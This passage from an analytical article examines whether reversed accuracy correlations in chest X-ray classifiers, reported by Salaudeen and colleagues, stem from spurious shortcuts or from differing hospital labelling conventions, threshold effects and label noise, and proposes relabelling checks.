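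But a disagreement over labels could also explain these differences. The NIH collection's 14 diseases do not include an enlarged cardiomediastinum, so an X-ray on which this is the only abnormality can be "no finding" in the NIH data and "finding" in MIMIC-CXR. Judged by the MIMIC-CXR labels, a network that had learned the NIH rule well would be wrong about such images more often than one that had learned it badly. Salaudeen and colleagues note in their appendix that the collections followed different annotation guidelines, but they treat this as one of several differences between the hospitals and do not measure its effect.

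Jarvis goes further and reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum. The over-representation of these patients in the subset does not establish this. If 6% of the selected images and 4% of all images had a condition, better models could still do better on most patients who had it. To support the claim, the researchers would have to calculate the correlation for all patients with the condition, including those OODSelect left out.

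### How opposite labels reverse the ranking

Suppose many networks learn the 1 cm rule for pneumothorax from the earlier example, but the new hospital counts every visible gap. The two rules give opposite labels to X-rays with a visible gap under 1 cm, so a network whose accuracy on these images is *a* by the training rule has an accuracy of 1 − *a* by the new hospital's labels. The networks that learned the training rule best therefore get the lowest scores on these images, even if none uses a shortcut.

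Reversing every label in a group of images changes the sign of the correlation but not its size, so 0.85 becomes −0.85. This also holds under the probit function, because Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) = −Φ⁻¹(*a*).

A small number of such images can reverse the ranking of networks on a much larger subset. In the next example, a new hospital has 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show a small collapse. By the training rule, the weaker of two networks correctly classifies about 80% of the small collapses and of the other images, and the better network correctly classifies about 95% of each. The table gives the number of images each network gets right by the new hospital's labels.

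| X-rays | Number | Weaker network | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small collapses, labelled by the opposite rule | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Other images that both networks get right | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| All remaining images | 2,000 | 200 | 1,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,400 | 8,600 |

The better network is more accurate overall, at 86% to 74%, so the two networks follow accuracy on the line. But someone searching for a reversal could choose the images in the first two rows. On those 8,000 images, the weaker network is right 90% of the time and the better one 88%. The ranking reverses on 80% of the test set, although the hospitals disagree about only 10% of it.

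The same calculation applies if a shortcut misleads the better network on the 1,000 images. Whatever the cause, the size of a reversed subset is not the number of images the problem affects. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, since it can be close to −1 even if the best and worst models are only two percentage points apart.

The MIMIC-CXR results also suggest that a minority of images can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. The correlation was −0.46 on the 55,000 images that OODSelect chose and 0.84 on the 55,000 that models misclassified most often. These two subsets must share at least 38,567 images, because there are only 71,433 in total.

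### Why the difficulty control does not exclude label differences

Salaudeen and colleagues control for general difficulty, and they give uniform label noise (labels that are wrong at random) as an example of it. But images with randomly wrong labels can still end up in a reversed subset. If a clerk has entered "no finding" for an X-ray with a visible abnormality, better models are more likely to detect the abnormality and so be marked wrong.

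Choosing the most misclassified images would not isolate these errors, because some of those images are correctly labeled but hard to read. Better models usually do better on these and do worse on the mislabeled ones, so a mixture could have a correlation near zero, which is roughly what the researchers found. OODSelect can pick out the mislabeled images and leave out those that are only hard to read.

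Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence against a large difference in labelling. The researchers tested vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions, without training them for this task on any of the X-ray collections. The models' accuracy on the training hospitals' images correlated with their accuracy on the selected MIMIC-CXR images at 0.94 or higher. If most of the selected images had labels that contradicted the training hospitals' rule, models that were more accurate on the training hospitals' images should have been less accurate on the selected ones, however they were trained.

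This does not rule out a smaller difference in labelling. The selected images could include many that are easy for all 1,800 trained models but that only the better vision-language models get right. Those images would produce a positive correlation among the vision-language models and outweigh a smaller number with opposite labels. The result suggests that the reversal depends on something the trained models learned from the four collections, which could be the collections' labelling habits or their shortcuts. The paper warns against taking the result as evidence that vision-language models are robust, partly because those models may already have been trained on these public datasets.

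### Two other possible causes

A reversal can also occur with no shortcut and no difference in labels, because some models flag more images than others. Suppose 70% of the training hospitals' images have a finding. One model detects 70% of the findings and correctly clears 90% of the normal images, so its accuracy is 76%. Another detects 90% and clears 80%, so its accuracy is 87%. If 60% of the new hospital's images have a finding and both models work equally well there, the second model is still more accurate, at 86% versus 78%. But on images labelled "no finding" it is less accurate, at 80% versus 90%. A search that selected mostly normal images would therefore find a reversal caused only by the models' thresholds.

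To check for this, researchers could set each model's threshold so that all the models flag the same share of MIMIC-CXR images, then repeat the search. They could also report the correlation among the selected images separately for each label.

Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that internal and external accuracy can become almost inversely related when models memorise mislabelled training examples and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. Text-mined chest X-ray labels contain errors, so this effect could have contributed to the reversal on MIMIC-CXR, even if the hospitals agreed on what counts as a finding.

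Part of the disagreement is about what "spurious correlation" means. Salaudeen and colleagues define spurious correlations as those that improve performance on the training hospitals' data and reduce it elsewhere. A local labelling habit fits that definition, because a model that learns it gains accuracy at the training hospitals and loses accuracy where staff follow another rule. The reversal is good evidence of spurious correlations in this broad sense, but much weaker evidence that the models rely on features unrelated to disease, such as the hospital marking in Jarvis's example.

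### A relabelling check for the selected X-rays

The October 2025 preprint and its appendices do not describe a test in which the researchers relabelled "no finding" by a stricter rule. Such a test could use the models' saved predictions, without retraining the 1,800 models.

The easiest version would use the existing reports. Researchers would keep an image as "no finding" only if its report mentioned no abnormality, including doubtful ones and conditions missing from some collections' lists. They would keep it as "finding" only if it showed a definite abnormality that all five collections label. They would then recalculate the correlation on the remaining selected images, using the 360 held-out models.

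Requiring all the rules to agree matters because the models were trained on four collections and so did not learn a single convention. A network may have learned to apply one rule to images that resemble CheXpert's and another to images that resemble VinDr-CXR's. Relabelling MIMIC-CXR by the NIH rule alone might therefore test a convention that the models were not applying to those images.

If the correlation stayed strongly negative, disagreements over doubtful or unlisted conditions could not be the main cause, but different habits among the radiologists who wrote the reports could still explain it. If the correlation became positive, the excluded images must have caused the reversal, but they might also be the images with the most devices or the faintest signs of disease. The researchers would then need to relabel them.

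For that, radiologists could read a random sample of the images OODSelect selected, mixed with a sample of those it left out, without seeing the original labels or the predictions. Both samples are necessary because OODSelect chose its images by comparing predictions with labels, so it may have collected ordinary labelling errors. The 40,000-image subset would be a better source than the 55,000-image one because its reversal is much clearer. A sample of about 1,000 might be enough to see the direction of the correlation, since random subsets of that size had a correlation of 0.66.

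If a different labeling convention caused the reversal, the new labels should differ from the old ones more often among the selected images than among the others, and mostly in one direction. For instance, many images might change from "finding" to "no finding" because the only abnormality was a slightly widened heart. If random errors in the old labels caused it, the changes should go both ways. In either case, the correlation between internal accuracy and the score on the selected images should become positive under the new labels. Careless rereading would not make it positive, because random mistakes in fewer than half of the labels weaken the correlation but do not change its direction.

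Running OODSelect on held-out images from the four training collections would provide a baseline. Those images share scanners, patients and labelling rules with the training data, so a change of hospital could not explain a reversal there. If OODSelect still found a reversed subset covering half of the images, a subset of that size on MIMIC-CXR would not be evidence of a shortcut that fails at a new hospital or of a new definition of "finding".
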